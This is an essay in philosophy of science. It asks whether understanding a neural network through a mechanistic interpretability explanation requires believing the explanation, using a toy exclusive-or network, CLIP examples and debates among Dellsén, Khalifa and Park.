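# Whether Understanding an AI Model Requires Believing Its Mechanistic Explanation

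## Mechanistic explanations, belief and acceptance

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs by describing the mechanisms inside them. Developers design the training procedure but not the mechanisms that result, and in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in their 2025 review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore study the inside of the trained network to produce a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the network's behaviour that names internal parts and describes what each part does and how the parts combine.

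Researchers often use a mechanistic explanation of an AI model well before anyone has shown it to be true. This raises an old question from the philosophy of science, whether a person can understand something through an explanation she does not believe.

The question comes up in practice with CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a given image on the internet. Researchers found that if they stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers could not explain the mistake until they looked inside CLIP and found neurons that respond both to images and to text.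 They could then easily predict similar mistakes.

Suppose that a researcher plans her next experiments around this account, and her predictions keep turning out to be correct. The account could still be wrong, because the neurons might respond to both pictures and words while another part of the network causes the misclassification. She knows this and has not decided whether to believe the account. It is not obvious whether she already understands the misclassification or will understand it only once she has grounds to believe the account.

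### What a mechanistic explanation contains

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its *weights* are numbers set by training that stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to an output. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers, whereas neuroscientists cannot measure a brain so completely.

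The parts in a mechanistic explanation are usually *features* rather than single weights or activations. Features are patterns in the activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a topic or a syntactic role. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and the thing represented the content. The difference matters because researchers can read the vehicle directly from the activations but have to infer its content.

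A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features spread over many neurons. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network trained to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features it finds depend partly on the experimenter's settings, and one that appears whole under one setting can split into several narrower ones under another. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the resulting lists of features.

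A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out some task. To test such claims, researchers rely heavily on *interventions*. They change an internal activation, for instance by setting it to zero or replacing it with its value from a different input, and observe what happens to the output.

Mechanistic description has no agreed formal definition, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote. Williams and colleagues apply to networks an informal definition from the philosophy of biology. It says that a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require an explanation to have two components. The "what" is an algorithm that is simpler than the network but reproduces its behaviour and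 tracks its internal steps. The "where" is a mapping that ties each variable of the algorithm to particular activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to concern the model itself, trace causes through a mechanism, be open to refutation, and be "ontic", meaning roughly that it refers to things the model really contains.

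The ontic condition raises the question of belief because anyone who offers an explanation of this kind makes a claim about what is in the network. Other people can rely on that claim whether or not they believe it. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. People can use a hypothesis as soon as someone has formed it, though testing it may take years.

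### One network and two accounts of it

For example, a network with two internal units, h1 and h2, can compute exclusive-or. This logical operation takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

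h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

If both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If exactly one input is 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and the output is 1. If both inputs are 0, h1 is 0, ReLU turns the sum of −1 inside h2 into 0, and the output is 0.

There are two natural ways to describe what is going on.

*Account A.* The network counts the active inputs and stores the count in h1. The unit h2 signals when both inputs are active. The network subtracts twice that signal from the count.

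*Account B.* The network computes OR, which is 1 when at least one input is on, and AND, which is 1 when both are. OR equals h1 − h2, and AND equals h2. The network subtracts AND from OR.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Account A: count − 2 × "both on" | Account B: OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
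| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Both accounts give the correct internal values and outputs for every row, because h1 − 2·h2 and (h1 − h2) − h2 are algebraically equivalent.

The two accounts are the same algebra with the terms grouped differently, but they differ as explanations because each has the network computing different intermediate results. In account A, a single unit holds a count with three possible values. Account B has no count, only an OR with two possible values that exists as a difference between two units. Accounts A and B are incompatible as Méloux and colleagues define the term, which applies when two explanations address the same behaviour with the same strategy of simplification but posit different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

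Researchers who look for features spread across several neurons cannot dismiss Account B merely because Account A gives each unit one job, since they already accept that a meaningful quantity need not have its own unit. Whether changing h1 or h2 by hand would decide between the accounts is a separate question. Similar ambiguity arises outside this toy example. Méloux and colleagues trained their own exclusive-or network and found many incompatible explanations that passed the field's usual tests.

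Unlike in most scientific cases, anyone who has read the three equations knows every fact about the network's arithmetic. But counts and ORs appear nowhere in the equations, and it remains open which account describes the mechanism. One could reply that nothing remains open, because both accounts are true or because the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Williams and colleagues lean towards this reply when they advise researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer speak of finding *the* mechanism by which the network computes exclusive-or.

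### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006). The word in this sense implies neither doubt nor deep conviction, so people can be said to believe that they have heads.

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise for explaining, predicting and planning, whether or not one believes it. In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén gives the example of a defence attorney who treats her client's innocence as given throughout her legal work, even though she may not feel that the client is innocent.

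Dellsén takes the distinction from L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true when the matter comes up, and to accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise in some context. A researcher can decide to work from Account B, but she can't decide to feel that it is true. Belief also comes in degrees, whereas a premise is either in use or not. Someone who accepts a claim must also accept the consequences she can see. If she accepts that h1 counts the active inputs, and she sees that two active inputs make a count of two, then she has to accept that h1 is 2 when both inputs are on. By contrast, people regularly fail to believe what follows from their other beliefs.

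Belief and acceptance usually go together, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. Other philosophers define the distinction differently. Bas van Fraassen, for example, bases it on what people can observe. Cohen's version suits laboratory work rather well. A researcher who plans her month around an account of CLIP has clearly adopted it as a premise, but we can't tell from her plan whether she also believes it.

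### Truth, belief and justification

A person has justification for a belief when her evidence, or some other good ground, supports it. On the standard analysis, knowledge is true belief with justification, plus a further condition that rules out being right by luck. This analysis bundles together three things that one might also require of someone who understands a network through an explanation:

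1. The explanation is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. The person has justification for believing it.

People discussing whether an explanation is "good enough" often conflate these three, but each can hold without the other two. For example, one true claim about the small network is that h2 is on only when both inputs are on, and one false claim is that h2 is on whenever x1 is on.

A student who has seen neither the equations nor the table fills in a worksheet at random and happens to write down the true claim. She does not believe it and has no justification for it. Her neighbour is certain of the false claim because x1 comes first in the formula. His belief is false and has no real justification. An engineer reads the false claim in technical documentation that has been accurate for years but contains a misprint here. The documentation's record gives her justification for believing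 the claim, but out of contrariness she does not believe it.

The engineer's case sounds odd because people usually treat "justified belief" as one condition, although it combines two, having a belief and having grounds for it. Someone who denies that understanding requires justified belief may be rejecting the first condition, the second, or both.

Philosophers call a state *factive* if a person can be in it only when its content is true. Knowledge is factive, so nobody can know that h2 is on whenever x1 is on, because that claim is false. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is also factive, since scientists seem to gain understanding from models they know contain falsehoods. This disagreement is independent of the one about belief, because a philosopher can hold that understanding requires a true explanation and leave open what attitude the person must take to it.

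### What there is to understand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) describes the object of understanding, to a first approximation, as connections, meaning how one thing depends on another. Philosophers usually call the attitude "grasping". Those who think grasping goes beyond assent usually explain it as an ability. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate what will happen if one part changes. Others, including Kareem Khalifa, hold that this ability is nothing special and that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation.

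Neither side equates understanding with the feeling of having understood, and that feeling is a poor guide. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong. A neat explanation of a network can produce the same feeling whether or not it is right.

Interpretability researchers have a more practical definition. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making process as being able to use knowledge about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. Most of this definition concerns use, and a person who merely accepts an explanation can use it as well as a believer can. But if "knowledge" is read strictly, according to the standard analysis, the definition makes justified belief a condition of understanding.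 Sharkey and colleagues were probably not taking sides in a dispute among epistemologists, so the word should not be given much weight. Without the word, however, the definition would be far more permissive, since a researcher might predict and control a network successfully using an account that she doubts.

*Explanatory understanding* is understanding why something happens, such as why the small network returns 0 when both inputs are on. On Account A, the answer is that the count is 2 and the doubled "both on" signal cancels it. *Objectual understanding* is the grasp of a whole subject, such as economic depressions, the Comanche dominance of the southern plains, or a network. The small network has only four possible inputs, so explaining its outputs comes close to understanding the whole network. With a language model, a researcher may have an excellent explanation of one behaviour and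 still have very little grasp of the model. This is Kästner and Crook's main complaint about explanation methods tailored to particular contexts. They argue that safety requires insight into how a system works as a whole, and that separate explanations, however many, do not provide it. Dellsén applies his arguments to both kinds of understanding.

Understanding a model also differs from using the model to understand the world. Sharkey and colleagues list both among the aims of their field. A network that predicts the structure of proteins may represent something about proteins that no biologist knows, and researchers hope to learn it by looking inside. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the representation through which a person understands the object. A driver who checks the fuel gauge uses it as a vehicle for learning about the fuel, while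 a mechanic who suspects that the gauge is broken makes it her object. A biologist who uses a network to learn about proteins is like the driver, and she needs the explanation to be right about the network and the network to be right about proteins. An interpretability researcher is like the mechanic. The network is her object and the mechanistic explanation is her vehicle, so she can understand the network well even if it is badly wrong about proteins.

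### The asymmetry claim

These terms allow an exact statement of the thesis in dispute. It has two parts.

(K) A person knows an explanation only if she believes it and has justification for believing it.

(U) A person can understand something through an explanation that she accepts, even if she neither believes it nor has justification for believing it.

The asymmetry claim combines (K), that knowing an explanation requires justified belief in it, with (U), that understanding through it does not. Someone's evidence may therefore allow them to understand through an explanation without entitling them to claim they know it. Dellsén takes (K) from the standard analysis of knowledge and argues for (U). Other philosophers reject (U), including Park (2018), who objects in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?* that if (U) were true, nobody could infer any claim about the world from what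 they understand.

(U) is a claim about what understanding consists in, and it does not imply that any explanation is fine to accept. Acceptance is voluntary, so a person can do it wisely or foolishly, and evidence may well bear on which. Nor does (U) make understanding easier than knowledge in every respect. According to the philosopher Bradford Skow, someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, yet not understand why it turned red, because they have no idea how acid has that effect. Others reply that this person does understand, though not very much. If Skow is right, understanding requires a fuller grasp of the explanation than knowledge does, even if it requires less belief.

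Most importantly, Dellsén still requires that the explanation through which a person understands be at least approximately correct. On his view, a researcher who works from Account A without believing it understands the network through that account if it is close to the truth, whatever her doubts, but not otherwise, however well her predictions turn out. Uncomfortably, she may be unable to tell from her evidence whether she understands the network in this way.

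## The case that accepting an explanation is enough

On what Dellsén calls the standard view, understanding is a kind of knowledge, so understanding why something happens means knowing its explanation. Other philosophers had attacked this view before him, for instance by arguing that someone who is right partly by luck can understand why something happens without knowing why. But the critics he discusses still assumed that understanding something requires justified beliefs about it. Jonathan Kvanvig, for example, denies that understanding is knowledge but describes it as a body of justified beliefs that fit together.

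Dellsén keeps the requirement of approximate truth. He argues separately against the requirements of justification and belief, so one argument could fail without undermining the other.

### Understanding without justification

Kvanvig thinks that justification comes with understanding because understanding makes a person's beliefs more coherent, and this coherence justifies them. For example, a historian's picture of a period becomes more coherent when she sees how the Comanche dominance of the southern plains fits with other facts about the period. Dellsén agrees that understanding often brings justification in this way but denies that it always does.

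Dellsén first points out that it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows the Comanches dominated the plains but has no justification for believing it. Replacing "knows that they dominated" with "understands their dominance" makes the sentence sound like a criticism of the person, but not a contradiction. He does not want to rest his argument on how sentences sound, so he describes two people.

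Dellsén considers Alice, a schoolgirl who has failed every assignment this year. When she first encounters geometry, she proves the Pythagorean theorem without a teacher or a textbook. Her proof is correct, and she sees how each step follows from the earlier ones. But to her it looks no different from her previous attempts at new subjects, which all failed, so she has good reason to think this one has failed too. Dellsén concludes that she clearly understands the theorem even though she is not justified in believing it.

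According to Dellsén, Bernie, a retired car mechanic, understands what is wrong with a car even though he isn't justified in his belief about it. Bernie's local newspaper warns that a convicted con man is coming to town and that nobody should believe anything he says. The next day the man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house, and he tells Bernie how it behaved just before it stopped. The description happens to be accurate, and Bernie correctly works out from it that the timing belt has broken. His belief is unjustified because he should know better than to trust the man.

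In both cases the person has evidence against believing the explanation, but that evidence is not part of the explanation. Alice's marks are not a premise of her proof, and the man's criminal record has nothing to do with why the timing belt broke. Dellsén uses this pattern to construct counterexamples from any case of understanding. Suppose someone who understands something gets evidence that is irrelevant to why the thing is as it is, but strong enough to remove her justification for believing the explanation. She still grasps the explanation as well as before, and so, he argues, she understands the thing as well as before.

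The recipe is easy to apply in interpretability. Suppose later experiments refuted a group's first ten published circuit explanations, but its eleventh is correct. The group's record is a strong reason not to believe the eleventh explanation, but it isn't part of how the network works. A reader who follows that explanation in detail is in Alice's position.

Even if Alice's proof gives her some justification, her bad marks defeat it. Dellsén argues that a belief whose justification has been defeated is not justified, so if understanding survives the defeat, it does not require justification. Some philosophers deny that it survives. On some theories, Alice's belief could still be justified if she has a knack for geometry, because a reliable process would have produced it. But the case supports the same conclusion if she was lucky and could never do it again, because she would still see how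 the steps of this proof follow.

Bernie's case is less clear than Alice's. Perhaps he understands only what would be wrong with the car if the description were accurate, and he is well justified in believing that. *Scientific Progress, Understanding, and Knowledge*, Dellsén's reply to Park, argues that this kind of conditional knowledge is too easy to acquire to count as understanding. Nicole Oresme had a theory of why hot goat's blood splits diamonds. He may have known how the theory would explain the splitting if the theory were true and the splitting real. But the theory was false and goat's blood does not split diamonds, so he made no scientific progress, which for Dellsén means that he gained no understanding. Bernie's grounds for trusting the description are hardly better than Oresme's grounds for his theory, but the important difference is that the description was true.

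The same reply gives a historical case closer to interpretability, because the evidence was insufficient rather than misleading. Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, by the motion of molecules. According to Dellsén, Einstein gave people an understanding of Brownian motion even though belief in neither the explanation nor the phenomenon was justified at the time, even in Einstein's own view. This judgment is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. Before Jean Perrin's work of 1908 helped to establish that molecules exist, nobody could have cited Einstein as an example of someone who understood without justification.

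### Understanding without belief

Alice and Bernie might irrationally believe their explanations, so their cases do not show that belief is unnecessary. Dellsén therefore introduces Carrie, a theoretical physicist in a world where string theory is true. She has built her career on explaining physical phenomena with string theory and become a leading contributor to it. She takes the theory as given in her work, but she has serious reservations about its methods and is not disposed to feel that it is even approximately true.

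Dellsén thinks Carrie clearly understands the fundamental structure of her world. She can explain any fundamental phenomenon as well as a colleague who believes the theory, and better than one who refuses to work with it. People might accuse her of lacking courage, but not of failing to understand. To explain things correctly from a set of true claims, a person has to master the claims and be willing to use them as premises. Someone who accepts the claims is already willing to use them this way, so she doesn't also need to believe them.

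*Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* (Dellsén 2018) adds an argument from simplicity. Accepting a claim is already a robust commitment. A researcher who derives consequences from Account B to see whether they are absurd has not accepted it, because she has no policy of relying on it when she explains the network. Since understanding already involves such a commitment, it is unclear what belief would add, and the simpler theory leaves belief out. This argument mostly shifts the burden of proof to opponents, and some have tried to meet it. Park, for example, holds that understanding without belief would not represent the world.

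Dellsén thinks Carrie would still understand even if she thought string theory was false, provided that she truly accepted it. But his argument does not depend on this, because someone who merely suspends judgement already lacks knowledge. The researcher who is undecided about her account of CLIP is therefore an easier case for him than one who disbelieves it.

A person may also fail to believe a claim despite having excellent evidence for it. Dellsén mentions a deeply religious biologist who cannot bring herself to believe the theory of natural selection but accepts it in her work. He argues that her colleagues should judge her explanations by her evidence and methods, regardless of what she privately believes. This example counts against requiring belief for understanding, but not against requiring justification, since the biologist has ample justification for the theory.

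Much of this case depends on what belief is. Carrie lacks belief in Cohen's sense, but a philosopher who defines belief as a readiness to reason and act as though something were true could reply that she believes string theory, whatever she feels, because she stakes her career on it.

### Twenty claims at 95 per cent

Dellsén's 2018 argument is harder to answer in this way, because it does not depend on feelings. He assumes only that belief is the attitude involved in knowledge, and he ties belief to confidence. The argument begins from a condition he calls *deductive cogency*. A set of claims is deductively cogent if it is consistent and contains everything that follows logically from the claims in it.

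In *Rational Understanding*, Dellsén argues that the claims a person uses to understand something should meet this condition. If the claims are inconsistent, at least one is false, and the explanation is incorrect. If they are not closed, she may not draw ordinary inferences from her own premises. In Dellsén's example, a historian named Barbara wants to know why Europeans emigrated to North America. She accepts that living conditions were harsh in northern Europe and that they were harsh in southern Europe. Unless she is willing to combine these two claims, she cannot explain why Europeans in general left. Similarly, in a circuit explanation, the claim that one component records where a name occurred in a text and the claim that another component reads such a record explain little until someone combines them.

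Justified belief does not have to be cogent, as the preface paradox shows. Someone who writes a long book can be justified in believing each claim in it and also in believing that it contains a mistake somewhere, as many authors admit in their prefaces. The writer's justified beliefs are then inconsistent.

Take a circuit explanation that consists of 20 claims, each saying what some part of the network does. Suppose that a researcher is 95 per cent confident of each, and that the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change her confidence in the others. The probability that all 20 are true is

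0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (20 times) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one claim is false. If belief requires a probability of at least 90 per cent, the researcher may believe each claim on its own and, just about, any two together (0.95² ≈ 0.90), but not any three (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). She may believe the whole explanation only if she is about 99.5 per cent confident of each claim.

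The researcher cannot explain the network's behaviour with only two claims at a time. If understanding required justified belief in the explanation, hardly anyone could understand anything through a long explanation. Dellsén concludes that understanding involves accepting an explanation rather than believing it. The researcher may accept all 20 claims and reason from them together, even though they probably contain an error.

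Mark Kaplan avoids this conclusion by holding that the author in the preface paradox should believe her book is free of errors, because on his view belief does not require high confidence. David Christensen has pointed out that this leads to absurd consequences. If the author also believes that anyone who writes an error-free book will win a lucrative prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car, then she should expect to be driving a sports car soon. Dellsén's researcher avoids such absurdities because she accepts her 20 claims only for the purpose of explaining the network. She can write in the limitations section of her paper that one of the claims is probably wrong. That remark is about her own fallibility and does not help explain the network, so the 20 claims do not have to be consistent with it.

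Dellsén's argument links justified belief to probability only by assuming that some probability is too low for justified belief. This threshold can be arbitrarily low, vague, and dependent on the stakes, because the probability of a long enough explanation will fall below it. Anyone who rejects this assumption has to allow that a person can be justified in believing what she rationally regards as almost certainly false.

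The figure of 36 per cent is less secure than the argument, because it assumes that the claims are independent, and claims about a circuit seldom are. If all 20 rest on the same sparse autoencoder and are either all true or all false, the whole explanation could be as probable as a single claim, at 95 per cent. If no two claims can be wrong together, the 5 per cent chances of error add up to 100 per cent, so one claim is certain to be wrong. The argument applies whenever the whole explanation is much less probable than each of its claims, which is common in long explanations but not inevitable.

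An opponent could also argue that understanding requires only a weaker belief, one the researcher is entitled to hold. With 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, there is a 92 per cent chance that at most two are false. So she may believe that the explanation is nearly right, and perhaps understanding requires only that belief, since Dellsén himself asks only for approximate truth. But she does not explain anything with the claim that at least 18 of the 20 are true, because it leaves open which 18. Her explanation uses all 20. This reply shows that her explanation relies on acceptance, but not that someone who lacked even the weaker belief would still understand.

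Dellsén, unlike Cohen, does not extend acceptance from decisions about what to think to decisions about what to do. He holds that practical decisions should depend on degrees of confidence, and that a rational person should not take any uncertain claim as given when making one. A company that relies on the circuit explanation to decide whether to release a model should therefore take into account a 64 per cent chance that the explanation contains an error, even if the company's researchers are right to accept it in their own work.

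### A model of what depends on what

Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* also gives a positive account of understanding, on which a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations (what it depends on and what depends on it). A model is any structure of information together with a key that matches its parts to parts of the phenomenon. Equations count once someone has specified what their variables stand for. Most of the relevant dependence is causal, but Dellsén includes other kinds, such as a theorem's dependence on the axiom that explains it.

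A dependency model of the exclusive-or network could be a diagram with arrows from the two inputs to h1 and h2, and from h1 and h2 to the output. The absence of an arrow between h1 and h2 is also information. Dellsén's example is Galileo's argument that the acceleration of a falling body does not depend on its mass. The argument does not explain why bodies accelerate as they do, but people who follow it understand falling bodies a little better. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a component makes no difference to some behaviour has improved her model of the network, even though she has not yet explained the behaviour.

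A model is comprehensive to the extent that it includes the relevant dependence relations, and accurate to the extent that it gets them right. A person's degree of understanding is proportional to both, and context determines how much is enough for people to say she understands. A gain in one can make up for a loss in the other, which leaves some room for idealisation.

This definition requires accuracy but not belief. Two researchers who grasp the same model of a network understand the network equally well, even if one is certain of the model and the other doubts it. If the model is wrong about how the network works, being certain of it does not improve the first researcher's understanding. Dellsén remarks that someone can understand the phlogiston theory of heat perfectly and still have only a limited understanding of heat, because the theory is radically false. Likewise, a researcher can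 master a published circuit explanation and answer every question about it, yet learn little about the network if the explanation is inaccurate. Because the definition does not require justification or belief, it relies mainly on accuracy to distinguish understanding from a coherent but false account.

Dellsén uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation connects a person's mind to the model. He does not derive the claim about belief from the dependency account, and a philosopher could adopt the same definition while thinking that grasping a model includes believing it.

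### Linnemann and Michels on scientific understanding

In March 2026, Linnemann and Michels objected in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping* that the dependency account cannot distinguish a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. They keep the account's central idea and propose two additions.

Their first complaint is that a dependency model can be accurate and comprehensive but too crude. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how populations of a predator and its prey, such as lynx and hares, change over time. Someone might grasp that the hare population's growth depends on its natural growth rate and on predation, and that the lynx population's growth depends on its death rate and on how much the lynx eat. She has identified every dependence relation correctly. But the equations also describe a cycle in which a rise in hares is always followed by a rise in lynx, and she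 could not work this out from what she grasps.

The exclusive-or network has the same problem on a smaller scale. The statement that its output depends on h1 and h2 is accurate and, as a list of dependencies, complete. But a person who knows only this cannot tell why two active inputs produce 0, because she does not know that the network subtracts h2 twice. Linnemann and Michels therefore also want to judge a dependency model by how much of the information in the relevant scientific model it preserves.

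They also argue that scientists know the limits of their models. A physicist who treats a basketball as a point without spin knows that this is good enough for estimating the angle of a throw but useless for advice about spin. A biologist who samples a lake with a net knows that her figures cannot include fish small enough to slip through the mesh. These facts are about the model or the data, so they would not appear in a list of what depends on what in the ball or the lake. Linnemann and Michels would attach them to the dependency model, and they would give a person less credit for understanding, or none, when she applies a model where it does not hold.

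Account A has limits of this kind. It describes h1 as a count of active inputs, which is right if every input is 0 or 1. If both inputs are 0.5, their sum is 1, so h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and the output is 1, the same as if one input were on and the other off. Someone who did not know that the account applies only to inputs of 0 and 1 would misread h1.

Neither objection challenges the claim about belief, and Linnemann and Michels explicitly take no position on what grasping is. The objection about crudeness concerns only what a model contains, and Carrie can accept a detailed model as easily as a rough one. The objection about limits comes closer to challenging the claim, because Linnemann and Michels describe scientists as aware of their models' limits, and awareness sounds much like knowledge. If it is knowledge, full scientific understanding requires some justified beliefs. But these are beliefs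 about where an explanation holds, and a person can have them without believing the explanation. Granting that they are required would be a modest concession for Dellsén, whose claim is about belief in the explanation itself.

Their proposal even helps him on one point. The newspaper's warning about the confidence man resembles the mesh of the net in that both affect how far someone can trust the data. If such information adds to understanding, reading the warning improves Bernie's understanding of the breakdown. On the standard view, however, the warning destroys his understanding because it destroys his justification.

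### Using Account A while undecided

Suppose a researcher explains the exclusive-or network with Account A but hasn't decided whether she believes it. She may use it to explain the network's outputs and build further explanations on it, as long as she accepts what follows from it. She may not switch to Account B partway through to make a step easier, because combining two incompatible accounts would make her premises inconsistent. If a colleague asks, she can say that she works with Account A and doubts it, but she should not claim to know that the network counts.

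Dellsén judges whether the researcher may accept Account A at all by comparing it with its rivals. Roughly, a person may accept a claim if some full account of the phenomenon that includes it is more probable, or perhaps significantly more probable, than every full account that implies the claim is false. The account doesn't need to reach any minimum probability. If the researcher gives Account A 40 per cent, Account B 35 per cent and some third account 25 per cent, she may accept A even though she thinks it more likely false than true. On the stricter version, if "significantly" means twice as probable, she may not accept A, because its lead over B is too small.

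A researcher can be undecided about Account A in two ways. She may think it is more probable than its rivals but not probable enough to believe, in which case Dellsén would allow her to accept it. Or she may consider A and B equally probable, in which case she should accept only what they have in common, such as that h2 is on exactly when both inputs are on. The second position is more natural here, because the exclusive-or network was built so that nothing in its arithmetic favours either account.

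The dependency account makes this result less serious. A and B agree on how h1 and h2 depend on the inputs and on how the output depends on h1 and h2. They disagree only about whether the network uses a count or an OR. If a researcher accepts Account A and it is wrong, she still has most of the dependencies right and so understands the network to a considerable degree. In a language model, rival accounts can locate the same computation in different components, so a researcher who accepts the wrong one may also get the dependencies wrong.

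## The case that understanding requires belief

On the standard view, which Dellsén attacks, a researcher does not yet understand her network if she doubts the account she uses to explain it. The philosopher Kelp calls defenders of this view explanationists and counts among them Carl Hempel, Wesley Salmon and Kareem Khalifa, who has developed a detailed recent version.

### Understanding as scientific knowledge

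Suppose a language model refuses to tell a user how to make a poison. A researcher traces the refusal to a circuit that seems to detect harmful requests, and she says the model refused because the circuit detected one.

Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* treats understanding as a matter of degree. A leading atmospheric physicist understands why the sky is blue better than her first-year student does, though both may understand it. De Regt and Höhl's review of the same title quotes his definition of the lowest degree, minimal understanding. A researcher minimally understands why a model refused a request if she believes that a particular circuit explains the refusal, and if that explanation is approximately true. She can understand the refusal better by learning more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, for example by finding out how training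 produced the circuit. She can also bring her grasp of an explanation closer to scientific knowledge.

For Khalifa, a person has scientific knowledge of an explanation if her belief in it is safe because of how she evaluated it. A belief is safe if she could not easily have been wrong. To evaluate an explanation scientifically, she has to consider the possible explanations, compare them, and base her beliefs on that comparison. One rival to the circuit explanation is that the model reacts to the word "poison" in any context. If the model readily answers a question about the history of poisons, that is evidence against the rival and makes her belief in the circuit safer.

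Knowledge requires belief, so anyone who knows that the circuit explains the refusal believes that it does. She must also believe that the circuit detects harmful requests, because otherwise it could not explain the refusal by detecting one. Comparing the explanation with its rivals justifies her belief. Someone who merely accepts the explanation may have compared the rivals just as carefully, but she lacks a belief for the comparison to make safe.

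This account makes sense of why scientists test explanations they already have. De Regt and Höhl describe Khalifa's main example, from particle physics. Bjorken's scaling laws explained certain results about particle scattering, but Khalifa denies that they gave physicists understanding, because they left out the underlying microphysics and had too little experimental support. Feynman's model supplied the microphysics, and physicists' understanding improved again when they compared the model with its rivals and judged it better. On Dellsén's dependency account, a physicist who grasped Feynman's model equally well before and after the comparison understood scattering equally well both times. Dellsén can say that the comparison gave the physicist reason to think she understood. But it is strange for a theory of scientific understanding to imply that the experiments added nothing to her understanding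 unless they also revealed new dependencies.

Khalifa holds that how much understanding is enough depends on context. On the road, he says, his skill with the gas pedal counts as understanding why his car moves, but in a repair shop it does not. Similarly, a rough grasp of the refusal might be enough for planning an experiment but not for certifying the model as safe. The standard never drops below minimal understanding, however, which requires belief, so the researcher must believe the explanation in both cases.

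She does not need justification in both, because minimal understanding requires only a belief and a roughly true explanation. Bernie therefore has minimal understanding of the breakdown, even though he believes his diagnosis on a con man's word. Alice's theorem falls outside Khalifa's account, which covers only empirical phenomena. Carrie lacks even minimal understanding because she does not believe string theory. So although she is a leading contributor to a true theory, she understands her world less well than a student who read one true explanation in a magazine and believed it.

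This ranking is hard to accept. De Regt and Höhl point out that a student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit without having any idea what would happen if a resistor replaced one of its lights. Carrie can answer such what-if questions about string theory. Khalifa thinks that anyone who has the concept of explanation can already answer some of them, and he could require more of this ability for minimal understanding. That would exclude the student, but Carrie still would not count as understanding string theory.

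### Park's six costs

Park argues that if understanding required neither justification nor belief, philosophers could not infer anything about the world from what they understand, or state their understanding without paradox. Understanding would not represent the world, deserve a central place in epistemology, or explain scientific progress, and it would be unclear how people misunderstand things. Dellsén answers some of these objections in his reply to Park's *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* (2017), and his other work suggests answers to the rest.

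Suppose the researcher says, "This circuit explains the refusal, but I don't believe the circuit does that." This sounds as absurd as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining." Philosophers call this puzzle Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. Park imagines a critic, Bob, who asks Carrie why energy went missing in a particle collision. She answers that it went into extra dimensions, then admits she doesn't believe this. Even if she hides her disbelief, Bob can ask whether she believes her answer and, if she doesn't, why he should.

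But such a sentence can be true. It may be raining when a man in a windowless room does not believe it is, and the absurdity arises only if he asserts both things. Likewise, the circuit may explain the refusal even if the researcher does not believe it does. The paradox therefore concerns what she can sensibly assert and does not show that understanding requires belief. Dellsén adds that a scientist who gives her opinion as a scientist reports what she accepts, and can explain her exact attitude if colleagues press her. The researcher can say without paradox, "Our working account is that this circuit detects harmful requests, and I am not convinced that it does." Bob, like the religious biologist's colleagues, should judge by her evidence and methods.

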